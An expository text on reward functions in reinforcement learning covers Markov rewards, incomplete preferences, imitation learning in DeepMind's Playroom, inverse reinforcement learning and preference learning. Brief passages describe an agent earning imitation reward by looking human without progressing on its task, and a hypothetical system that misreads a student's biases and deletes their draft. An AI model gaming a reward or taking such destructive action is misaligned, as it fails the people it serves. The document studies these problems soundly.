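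The music goal violates the fifth condition. Suppose an episode consists of two visits, first to the kitchen and then to the study. An owner who wants music in exactly one room prefers a quiet study if music played in the kitchen, and music in the study if the kitchen was quiet. The factor γ(*t*) can shrink a preference but cannot reverse it, so no Markov reward can express this goal.

A reward function can express the goal of playing music in *at most* one room if the discount can vary. The robot receives a reward of 1 the first time it keeps quiet, and the discount then drops to zero, so later rewards don't count. All three acceptable policies receive a total of exactly 1, and the unacceptable one receives 0. The earlier proof that this was impossible assumed a single fixed discount.

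### The person who asked

In the cup task, the goal belongs to the person who asked, who doesn't see what the robot sees. Bowling and colleagues adapt their result to this situation. The designer receives a separate stream of observations and has preferences over histories of them. She works out the rewards, multiplies in the discounts, and sends the results to the agent. If her preferences meet the five conditions, there is a reward that depends only on her latest observation.

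The designer's observations can include memories and things the robot's camera misses, such as a laptop behind a stack of books. In the raters' example of the red and white balls, a picture of the white ball dropping into the box looks the same whichever colour the setter chose, so a reward that depends only on the picture must give both cases the same score. A setter who remembers the chosen colour can score them differently.

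Software can also store the memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes *reward machines*, which store just enough about the past to turn a history-dependent reward into a Markov one. In its mining example, the agent must complete steps in a set order, and the final reward is 1 if it collected gold on the way or 1.1 if it collected platinum. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) takes a similar approach, adding fictitious states to the environment.

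This largely answers the objection that a reward cannot reflect the manner and order of events. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that without careful engineering, Markov rewards cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise or the value of a coherent story. If the state includes a list of outstanding promises, a Markov reward can depend on whether they are kept. But somebody has to decide whether "I'll try to get to it" was a promise, and hand-written rewards fail on that kind of vagueness.

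For chat assistants, the Markov restriction matters even less, because an assistant normally receives the conversation so far as its input, and a reward model can read the same transcript. The remaining problem is learning such a reward. Abel and colleagues warn that the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that history-based rewards may not be a reasonable target for learning at all.

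### When neither reply is better

Extra memory does not answer an objection to completeness. Suppose a bereaved user shows an assistant a clumsy poem for a funeral and asks for an opinion. One possible reply is kinder and another is more honest. Someone might think that neither is better, but that they are not equally good either. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the kinder reply, perhaps fixing an awkward phrase, should make it the better one. If the person still can't rank them after that change, the original replies were not equally good.

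Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection by drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that resist comparison, such as happiness and justice. Chang remarks that a stick can only be greater than a billiard ball in some respect, such as length or mass. Completeness rules out such cases because it requires a ranking of every pair. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan advise researchers to know which goals they exclude by using a reward and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not conclude that researchers should abandon rewards.

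*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that utility functions can at best approximate human preferences. This is the hardest objection to scalar reward to answer, because it applies even to a reward that depends on the whole history.

A reward function can still approximate a user's incomplete preferences. The assistant has to send some reply, so a designer can fill the gaps with numbers that respect the preferences the user does have. The assistant will then sometimes act on a preference that nobody holds, but it need not violate any real one. This seems tolerable for a single user, but it is more worrying when one assistant settles the same question in the same way for millions of people.

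Vamplew and colleagues would keep the objectives separate, so that an agent can notice an unfamiliar trade-off and refer it to a person. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Asking a person is sensible when there is time, though they admit that sometimes there isn't. Many household requests don't raise the issue, because most people can say whether they prefer a cup within reach or a cup on the laptop.

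### Risk, limits and absolute priorities

Skalse and Abate studied goals that involve risk or several objectives, and found that Markov rewards with a fixed discount cannot express most of them. Giving the reward a longer memory is enough for some of these goals, but no amount of memory will help with those that conflict with the four basic conditions.

Someone might prefer a policy that always scores 5 to one that scores 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the second averages 5.5. Economists usually model such caution by applying a curved function to the score, such as the square root. The safe policy then scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the risky one ½√11 ≈ 1.66. Skalse and Abate proved that a designer cannot transform a Markov reward in this way when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards then rank every conceivable trajectory alike, the totals under one equal the totals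 under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Whether a further gamble is worth taking depends on how much reward the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward doesn't take that into account. If the state includes the running total, the designer can set each reward to the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one, which is the formula *r*(*t*; *h*) again.

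Skalse and Abate proved that one Markov reward can replace several only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose three replies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for helpfulness and honesty, and a user judges each reply by the lower of its two scores. The user will choose the third. But with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the third reply always scores 4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 5, so no such weighting ranks the third reply first.

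Vamplew and colleagues raise this point against *Reward is enough*, which notes that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They are right that weighted sums are too limited. But a single number can still work for this user if the designer waits until the reply is finished and sets the reward to the smaller of its two scores, which gives 0, 0 and 4.

The problem is deeper when a goal limits an average over many episodes. Suppose an owner wants a robot to deliver cups as fast as possible while breaking no more than 1% of them. A careful route takes 60 seconds and breaks none. A fast route takes 20 seconds and breaks 2%, so the owner prefers the careful route. But a robot that chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin before each delivery averages 40 seconds and breaks exactly 1%, and the owner prefers this to either route alone. This preference violates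 independence, which implies that mixing the careful route with a worse one can never improve it.

No penalty for breakages makes the coin toss the single best policy. If the penalty for each broken cup equals 2,000 seconds of delay, the two routes tie, since 20 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 60. With any smaller penalty, always rushing is best, and with any larger one, always taking care is best.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar example. They reply that such goals fall outside what they mean by rational preferences, and that a list of rewards can express more than a single reward only by violating at least one of the conditions. This defends the theorem, but it does much less for the reward hypothesis, which was supposed to cover everything people mean by goals, including ordinary business goals such as a limit on breakages. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary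 Light* (2025) correctly argues that the reward hypothesis can accommodate many drives, because a fixed formula can combine them and the state can hold any weights that vary with context. The hypothesis does fail for limits on expected values, though the practical damage is modest because researchers already have training algorithms for goals with such limits.

People's choices also violate independence in simpler settings. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, which should make no difference under independence. Bowling and colleagues answer such evidence by separating people's goals from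 how they behave in pursuing them. This answer helps less when the reward has to be learned from people's choices, because the learner then relies on that behaviour to infer the goals.

Giving one concern absolute priority violates the continuity condition. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a designer who regards one outcome as so bad that no benefit could justify even the smallest chance of it. No scalar reward can express this preference. The designer needs two numbers for each option, one for safety and one for everything else, with the second used only to break ties in the first. But a robot with an absolute duty not to scald anyone could never carry tea through an occupied house. Most people who say "safety first" probably mean that the penalty for harm should be very large, which a scalar reward can express.

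### What the agent could have done

An owner might tell a robot never to lock itself out, or never to do anything it can't undo. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is an instruction that the agent always be *able* to return to where it started, even if it never does.

In any single environment, an ordinary reward can express a modal task, because the designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. But no single ordinary reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the task only appears to be modal. In related work on tasks in general, Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a Markov reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them. A company that sells robots to thousands of households may therefore need a different reward for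 each home. Skalse and Abate object that designing a reward for each environment takes detailed knowledge of that environment, which reinforcement learning is meant to do without. But the people who live in a home have that knowledge, and can see, for example, when the robot has let the door close with the key inside.

People also care about situations that never arise. A parent may want a robot that would stop if a child ran in front of it, even if no child ever does. Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories, so on their account the safer robot is no better in a home where no child runs out. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, where the policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. For the robot, the obvious remedy is to add training episodes in which a child, or a convincing dummy, runs out.

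### How much of the difficulty this explains

A reward can express the goal of the cup task by giving a history a utility of 1 if the person would call the finished episode a success and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected utility is then how often it succeeds, and ranking policies by expected utility meets the first four conditions. This reward is like the one for winning at Go, with a person's verdict in place of the rules. The cup program in the previous section therefore failed because nobody could write code to predict the verdict, not because no reward could express the goal.

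The theorems do explain some narrower failures. They show why a reward for conversation must take earlier remarks into account, why adding up separate scores for good qualities can favour lopsided replies, and why no penalty can replace a limit on average breakages. They also matter for learned rewards. Skalse and Abate note that most reward-learning algorithms fit a scalar, Markov reward to their data, and will fit the wrong kind of function if people's preferences have a different structure. They leave for future work the question of how much worse an agent would behave as a result.

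Even when all five conditions hold, someone still has to supply the preferences. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that turns preferences into a reward by sorting the possible transitions from worst to best and then finding the gambles at which the person is indifferent. It is efficient, because the work grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions. But even for images as small as the Playroom agents', with ordinary 24-bit colour, the number of possible images has almost 50,000 digits, so nobody can compare them one by one. A usable training signal therefore has to come from a tiny sample of what people do or judge, and extend to situations that no person has seen.

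## Imitating people instead of maximising a reward

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* argues that an agent should first imitate people and only then learn from their judgements of its behaviour. The most direct way to use those judgements is to have someone mark each of the agent's attempts as a success or a failure, but the Playroom team thought this a hopeless way to begin. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so almost every attempt would be marked a failure, and the agent would learn very little.

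### How much a verdict can teach

A verdict can carry no more information than its *entropy*, which measures in bits how uncertain the verdict was beforehand. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A verdict carries *H* = 1 bit of information if the agent succeeds half the time, but only about 0.011 bits if it succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Almost 90 verdicts on the weaker agent therefore carry as much information as one verdict on the better agent. If every attempt lasted the Playroom's full two minutes, the judge would watch the weaker agent for about 33 hours, on average, before seeing a success.

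Recordings of people give a model much more information than verdicts on its behaviour, which may come only after many thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). For written text, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can learn up to 16 bits from each token early in training, and still a few bits once it predicts text well.

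But counting bits can understate how much a model learns from verdicts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred steps, and sometimes noticeably within ten. It argues that this happens because a verdict's single bit is about success at the task, while most of the bits in a text are about choices of wording that hardly affect success. It also argues that this works only for models that are already strong, because verdicts carry too little information to teach a model language from scratch, so imitation has to come first.

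Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, but they could learn by playing against themselves. A beginner that plays a copy of itself wins about half the time, so each result provides close to 1 bit of information from the start. A robot learning to fetch cups has no evenly matched opponent to provide this kind of feedback.

The Playroom team also relies on a result called the *performance difference lemma*. Let π\* be an expert's policy and π the agent's. Let *d*\*(*s*) be the average number of times per episode that the expert reaches situation *s*, and let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent would go on to collect if it took action *a* there and then followed its own policy. Then

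*J*(π\*) − *J*(π) = Σₛ *d*\*(*s*) Σₐ [π\*(*a* | *s*) − π(*a* | *s*)] *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The agent falls short of the expert to the extent that it is less likely to choose good actions in the situations the expert reaches. In the cup task, one such situation is standing over the right cup with an open gripper. An untrained agent almost never gets there, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do next. It would already have to be fairly competent to get there often.

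The lemma also implies that if the agent chooses each action with the same probability as the expert in every situation the expert reaches, then every bracket is zero and so is the gap. This holds for any reward, so nobody has to write the reward down.

### Behavioural cloning

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict what a human demonstrator did next. At each step of a recording, the policy sees what the person saw and assigns a probability to every possible action. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

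*L*(θ) = −E[Σₜ ln π_θ(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)],

where *a*ₜ is the person's action at step *t* and *o*₁ to *o*ₜ are the observations so far. A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01.

The loss comes from a standard measure of how much the agent's distribution of whole episodes differs from people's. The probability of an episode is the policy's probability of choosing each action multiplied by the probability of each response from the world. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the world drop out because the policy's parameters do not affect them. The designers therefore do not need to model how the world responds, such as how a cup falls, and the agent does not need to act while it learns.

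A drawback of learning without acting is that one mistake can lead to more. Suppose a robot trained by cloning closes its gripper a centimetre short of the cup. In the recordings, people who had just closed the gripper were usually holding something and setting off to deliver it, so the robot may set off too, without the cup. It is then in a situation that few of the recordings cover, so its training is a poor guide and further mistakes are more likely.

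*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* cites a 2011 analysis by Ross and colleagues of how fast such errors can compound. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action at each step, let *T* be the number of steps, and suppose that a bad step loses at most 1 unit of reward. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected loss would grow as ε*T*. Because a mistake may also spoil every later step, the bound grows as ε*T*². With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100,

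ε*T* = 0.1, but ε*T*² = 10.

If one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps in 100, which is within the bound but almost fifty times the loss from isolated mistakes. Doubling the length of the episode doubles ε*T* and quadruples ε*T*². Playroom solvers averaged 28 seconds per task, or about 420 actions at the agent's rate of 15 a second. With the same ε, about a third of episodes of that length would contain at least one mistake.

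Most mistakes are minor. An agent that turns its camera too far can turn it back if its training recordings show people correcting the same mistake. Slightly clumsy demonstrators are therefore useful, because flawless demonstrations never show how to recover.

### A reward for passing as human

Another remedy is to let the imitator act, and to train it on the situations it gets itself into. *Generative adversarial imitation learning*, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, does this with a second network, the *discriminator*. The discriminator sees samples of behaviour from people and from the agent, and learns to estimate the probability *D* that a sample came from a person. The agent's reward at each step is

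*r* = −ln(1 − *D*).

The reward is 0.11 when *D* is 0.1, 0.69 when *D* is 0.5, and 2.3 when *D* is 0.9. Reinforcement learning then makes behaviour that passes as human more likely. The robot with the empty gripper can discover by trial and error that turning back to the cup earns more reward than walking on.

The discriminator keeps training as the agent changes, so the reward changes too. For any situation *s*, the ideal discriminator is

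*D*(*s*) = π\*(*s*) / (π\*(*s*) + π(*s*)),

where π\*(*s*) and π(*s*) are how often people and the agent are in that situation. If the agent is there too often, *D* falls below one half and the reward drops. In theory, training ends when the agent's behaviour matches people's and the discriminator can only guess.

A discriminator trained on video can learn many useless ways to tell people from agents. For example, it might memorise the shade of a patch of wall in one human recording. The Playroom team therefore cropped, rotated and distorted the discriminator's images at random. They also gave it an *auxiliary loss*, an extra training task meant to improve the features a network learns. The task was to tell whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode.

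The policy was trained on the same exercise, and on another in which it identified the coloured objects in view. It also kept training with behavioural cloning, which taught it which actions to choose. The discriminator received only short sequences of images and words, so its reward encouraged the agent to reach the situations that people reach.

The resulting reward depended on the instruction. In one episode, a solver had to put a white robot on the bed, and the reward rose when the solver found the robot and again when it put the robot down. When the researchers changed the colour in the instruction and scored the same video again, most of that reward disappeared. But the reward was high at the start in both cases, because an agent waiting for an instruction looks much like a person waiting for one. An agent could therefore earn reward for looking human without making progress on the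 task.

The team first compared its methods on a single task, putting a named object on the bed, using 40,498 successful human episodes. The agent learned nothing from the adversarial reward without cloning, even with the auxiliary losses. With cloning alone, it put objects on the bed apparently at random. Combining the two worked reasonably well, as did cloning with auxiliary losses, and using all three worked best. The adversarial reward's failure without cloning fits the entropy argument, because a discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from a human, so nearly everything the agent tries earns about the same low reward.

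### Results in the Playroom and the Playhouse

For the full range of Playroom requests, human raters judged recordings of each agent as it responded to instructions that people had given.

| Solver | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| Cloning without vision | 2% |
| Cloning | 20% |
| Cloning and auxiliary losses | 37% |
| The same, with the adversarial reward | 47% |
| The same, with replayed human setters | 57% |
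| People | over 90% |

Solvers trained with a learned setter that stood in for the human, but early in training its instructions were often impossible to follow. The last addition replaced the learned setter in half of the practice episodes with a replay of what a real setter had done and typed. The best agent trained this way, and it succeeded 59% of the time when people gave it instructions live.

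Of the parts added to plain cloning, the auxiliary losses brought the largest gain, 17 percentage points, mainly by helping the agent connect words with what it saw. So the plain cloner's main problem was probably understanding the request, followed by drifting off course. This is tentative because the researchers added the parts in one fixed order and trained each design only twice. The exercise about visible objects also relied on simulator labels, which a real robot would not have.

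Cloned agents could generalise beyond their training data. The team removed the episodes containing orange ducks, about 23,000 in all, but kept those with other ducks and other orange things. An agent trained on the remaining data could lift an orange duck and name its colour almost as well as one trained on everything. Training on one kind of request also helped with others. An agent trained on only an eighth of the recordings about positioning objects reached 7% of full performance on the positioning test. Adding all the recordings of other requests raised this to 60%.

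A year later, the team built the Multimodal Interactive Agent for the larger Playhouse. They dropped the adversarial reward and the simulator's labels, but kept the cloning and the task of matching images to instructions. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning*, report that the agent succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, 75% of the rate people achieved as solvers. (The technical paper's abstract gives 75% as the success rate itself.) The participants were not trying to make it fail. The agent sometimes asked what an ambiguous instruction meant, although nobody had programmed it to.

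The agent did better when it looked about four times a second and committed to eight small movements each time. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* offers several possible reasons, including that successive images differ more, but doesn't settle on one. Fewer decisions would also give errors fewer chances to compound.

The two environments differ too much to compare 59% with 70%. But when trained on the old Playroom recordings, the new agent scored 20% higher on average in the scripted tests than the earlier agent with cloning and auxiliary losses. A better network could therefore replace at least some of the additions to cloning. It is unclear whether the adversarial reward would still have helped, because the comparison did not include the agents that used it.

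More recordings and larger networks both raised success rates, but the agent still needed new demonstrations to learn new words. It could not follow an instruction to "clear" a table without training on examples of people doing so, though about an hour of examples was enough. It needed less than 12 hours of examples for a new object, a drum.

### Imitation in the agents of 2025 and 2026

Most large agents still begin with imitation, though on a much larger scale than the Playhouse. The *pretraining* of a language model is behavioural cloning applied to text. The model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote, with the same loss as above.

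Pretraining doesn't prepare a model well for acting, because ordinary text contains few step-by-step records of someone carrying out a long job on a computer. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, developers address this with *mid-training*, in which the model imitates data that resembles the behaviour they want. One aim is to make the model succeed at least occasionally, so that reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce. DeepMind made much the same argument in 2020. SIMA 2, the game-playing agent, also learned from recordings of people before it practised by itself.

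Fewer of the demonstrations show a person doing the agent's own job than in the Playroom. Most are texts that people wrote for other purposes, and developers can also train on records of other models at work. The leading companies have not disclosed how much of their mid-training data comes from people. Training still usually starts with imitating people, but the last and most specialised stages may use no human demonstrations.

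### Copied mistakes and wasted effort

A cloned policy learns whatever its demonstrators did, including their mistakes. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention in its own recordings. Removing failed episodes helps only a little, because raters judged 93% of the human instruction-following episodes successful, and a successful episode can still be clumsy.

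Cloning also gives every step the same weight. In the Playhouse, solvers were idle for an average of 69% of the time. Suppose an episode has 420 steps, of which 419 are routine and one decides which cup to pick up. Policy A gives the person's action a probability of 0.99 on routine steps but only 0.5 on the decisive one. Policy B gives it 0.98 on routine steps and 0.99 on the decisive one. Their losses are

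A: −419 ln 0.99 − ln 0.5 ≈ 4.9
B: −419 ln 0.98 − ln 0.99 ≈ 8.5.

Cloning favours A over B, even though A picks up the right cup half the time and B almost always does. Similarly, the Playroom agents trained with the adversarial reward predicted human actions less accurately but did better at the tasks.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that training a language model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, and the same weakness may explain why. According to the essay, imitation spreads its corrections over every token, most of which did not affect the result.

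Cloning also gives an agent no direct reason to do better than its demonstrators. The loss is lowest when the agent behaves exactly as they do, so taking a quicker route to the cup would increase it. An imitator can still beat its typical demonstrator in a limited way. If each person takes a wrong turn one time in ten, but at different places, a policy that always takes the most common turn will avoid nearly all of these errors, though it will still repeat any error that most people make.

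### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to get past these limits by working out the goal behind a demonstration. While ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to learn a policy, the inverse method looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. An agent can then train on that reward. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of a strong Go player's games. If the reward can depend only on the final position, the method will find that the player tends to win. An agent trained to win can then practise positions the player never faced, and may end up stronger than the player.

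To allow for human error, most methods assume that people choose better actions more often:

*P*(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. If people put a cup on the table 88% of the time and on the floor 12% of the time, the table must be worth about ln(88/12) ≈ 2 units more. Economists use closely related models. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that inferred what Danish car buyers wanted while taxes on new cars were high, and then predicted what they would do if taxes fell. There was little past variation in the tax to learn from, so a model that only copied buyers' past behaviour would have been of little use.

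The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used a model with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommended routes improved by 16–24% on the researchers' measure. Route choice suits the method unusually well because a road map lists the alternatives and millions of people choose among them every day. For a request like "make this room feel cosier", there is no such list, and millions of people aren't making the same choice every day.

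Even perfect demonstrations do not fully determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that rewards differing only by *reward shaping* (bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged) produce the same expert behaviour, so no amount of data can distinguish them. This is harmless while the agent stays in the same environment, but in a new one, a bonus calculated from the old environment may change which policy is best.

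### Goals and errors

Human demonstrators are imperfect, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this creates a much worse problem. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*).

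Suppose a robot watches a woman who leaves cups at the edge of her desk and regularly knocks them off. Each of these explanations fits everything she does:

- She wants her cups intact but is careless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, broken cups included, and does it perfectly.
- She wants nothing at all and acts from habit.
- She wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and always chooses the worst way to get it.

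The robot should move the cups back from the edge if the first explanation is right, but leave them alone if the second is. More observation will not help, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Any reward is compatible with any policy, since the planner might ignore the reward and return that policy regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without assumptions about the planner, no way of acting on the woman's behalf is safe, because whatever the robot does, some compatible reward makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

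*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit on AI systems that have only a passive archive of observations. Suppose two possible worlds would produce identical archives, but the person prefers a different action in each. The system chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds, and the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it is right at most half the time. A longer archive doesn't help if it would still be identical in both worlds.

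Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The perverse explanations are easy to build from the policy itself, so they are hardly longer than the shortest description of what the woman does. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation must also include a description of how biased she is in every situation, which takes many more symbols.

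Perverse explanations are provably simple, given a reasonable programming language, but the claim that sensible ones are more complex is only a conjecture. A sensible account of human goals and errors is surely complicated, but so is human behaviour. If goals and errors produce the behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour might have to include them, and the perverse explanations would then have no advantage. An explanation that is "nearly as simple" as another can also be much less likely. Under the usual way of turning length into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's odds, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and nobody has a principled way to choose one, so it would be reckless to let that choice determine what a robot thinks its owner wants.

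One might object that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists divide the world into laws and starting conditions, and someone could propose that the only law is "whatever happens, happens". But a physicist who could predict every event would have finished most of the job, while a robot that could predict the woman perfectly would still not know whether to move the cups. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the related point that we ascribe preferences to people in order to satisfy them, not just to predict what they will do.

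### Assumptions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the task requires *normative assumptions*, not that it is impossible. These assumptions are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently share many of them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained the behaviour of someone choosing where to eat. A program that allowed for false beliefs and wavering resolve favoured the same three kinds of explanation.

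The assumptions have to be roughly right. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who allows a month for a paper, stays up late and still misses the deadline. The student probably misjudged how long the work would take. A system that wrongly attributes the behaviour to a weakness for immediate pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can keep writing.

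Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the goals of some tasks are already known. With simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But an exact planner based on a slightly wrong assumption did better than the learned one, because the neural network's errors in representing the planner outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

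A known bias can make a person's behaviour more informative about their reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who could head for either of two rewards by passing a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for aspects of a task that the demonstrator may have overlooked, such as how close a cup passes to a laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. It then assumes that the person had the same goal throughout, but paid attention to those aspects in the new demonstrations and may not have in the old ones.

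The problem is much milder for interactive agents than for silent observers, because a setter in the Playroom says what she wants and can say afterwards whether she got it. Her words and verdicts are still behaviour, and could in principle come from someone who always says the opposite of what she means. Learning from them requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say, which is very safe for a request to fetch a cup but less safe when a tired rater has to judge a long answer on an unfamiliar subject.

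## Learning a reward from comparisons between behaviours

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. Few could make a simulated robot do a backflip by controlling each joint, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In *preference learning*, a network learns a reward from many such choices, and an agent then trains on that reward. Unlike imitation, this method can reward the agent for performing better than anyone could demonstrate.

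### From choices to a utility

Suppose a robot is told to "set a cup down near me" and tries twice. In attempt A it leaves the cup within arm's reach, and in attempt B it leaves the cup on the far corner of the desk. One person's choice of A does not reveal how much better A is. But people will not always agree about pairs like this one, and if 95 people in 100 choose A, the difference is probably larger than if 55 do.

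The *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes this precise. It gives every behaviour a utility *U* and assumes that

*P*(A over B) = σ(*U*(A) − *U*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

If *U*(A) = 3 and *U*(B) = 2, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 predicts 50%, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Only the gap matters, so utilities of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction as 3 and 2. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

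To fit the utilities, a network takes in a behaviour, such as a video or a written answer, and outputs a number. Training adjusts the network to reduce

*L* = −Σ ln σ(*U*(chosen) − *U*(rejected)),

summed over all the recorded choices. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, a person who chooses A adds 0.31 to the loss, and a person who chooses B adds 1.31. Choices that the network predicted badly therefore change it most. The trained network is a reward model, and it can score behaviours that nobody has compared. The agent can query it millions of times without troubling anyone.

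### Live praise and short clips

In TAMER, an older approach that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer signals approval or disapproval as the agent acts. As *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes it, TAMER records each signal as −1, 0 or 1, learns to predict the signals, and always takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not plan ahead because, as *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains, the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it. People take a moment to react, so the system has to work out which action they were judging.

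In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the video game Bowling, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. But the agent learned only while someone watched, and many tasks need thousands of hours of practice.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined a reward model with large-scale reinforcement learning. The agent practised and tried to raise its predicted reward while contractors compared pairs of clips from its recent behaviour and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to choose. With 30 minutes to five hours of human time per task, agents learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks without seeing the real score. About an hour of comparisons was enough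 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The researchers had to adjust the Bradley–Terry model for human error, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random. The model therefore never predicts more than a 95% chance that a person will choose one clip over another, however much the two clips' predicted rewards differ. The researchers also let contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the training data.

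### Four kinds of evidence about one reward

A comparison is one of several ways a person can tell a robot what she wants. Each way requires the learner to assume something different about her.

| Feedback | Example | What the learner assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | She sets a cup on the desk herself | She did roughly the best thing, out of everything she could have done |
| Comparison | She prefers attempt A to attempt B | She can usually tell which of the two is better |
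| Absolute score | She gives an attempt 7 out of 10 | A 7 means the same today as it did last week |
| Correction | She pushes the robot's arm away from her laptop | The new path is better than the old one, and better than other pushes would have given |

People often don't score behaviour on an absolute scale. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites studies in which people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. A delivery robot that improves could therefore be praised for a delivery in its first week and criticised for an identical one in its tenth. Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks people gave comparisons more easily than scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

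Jeon and colleagues show that one formula covers all four kinds of feedback. They treat whatever a person does as a *reward-rational choice*, meaning a choice from a set of options *C* that is approximately the best for a hidden reward *r*. A second ingredient, the *grounding* ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability that she chooses option *c* is

*P*(*c* | *r*) = exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*′))),

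where the sum covers every option *c*′ in *C*, and β measures how reliably she picks better options. If β = 0, she chooses at random. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the behaviours she could have shown. For a push, the grounding is a smooth path close to the robot's original one that passes through the point where she moved the arm. Even switching the robot off counts as evidence, because she could have let it finish.

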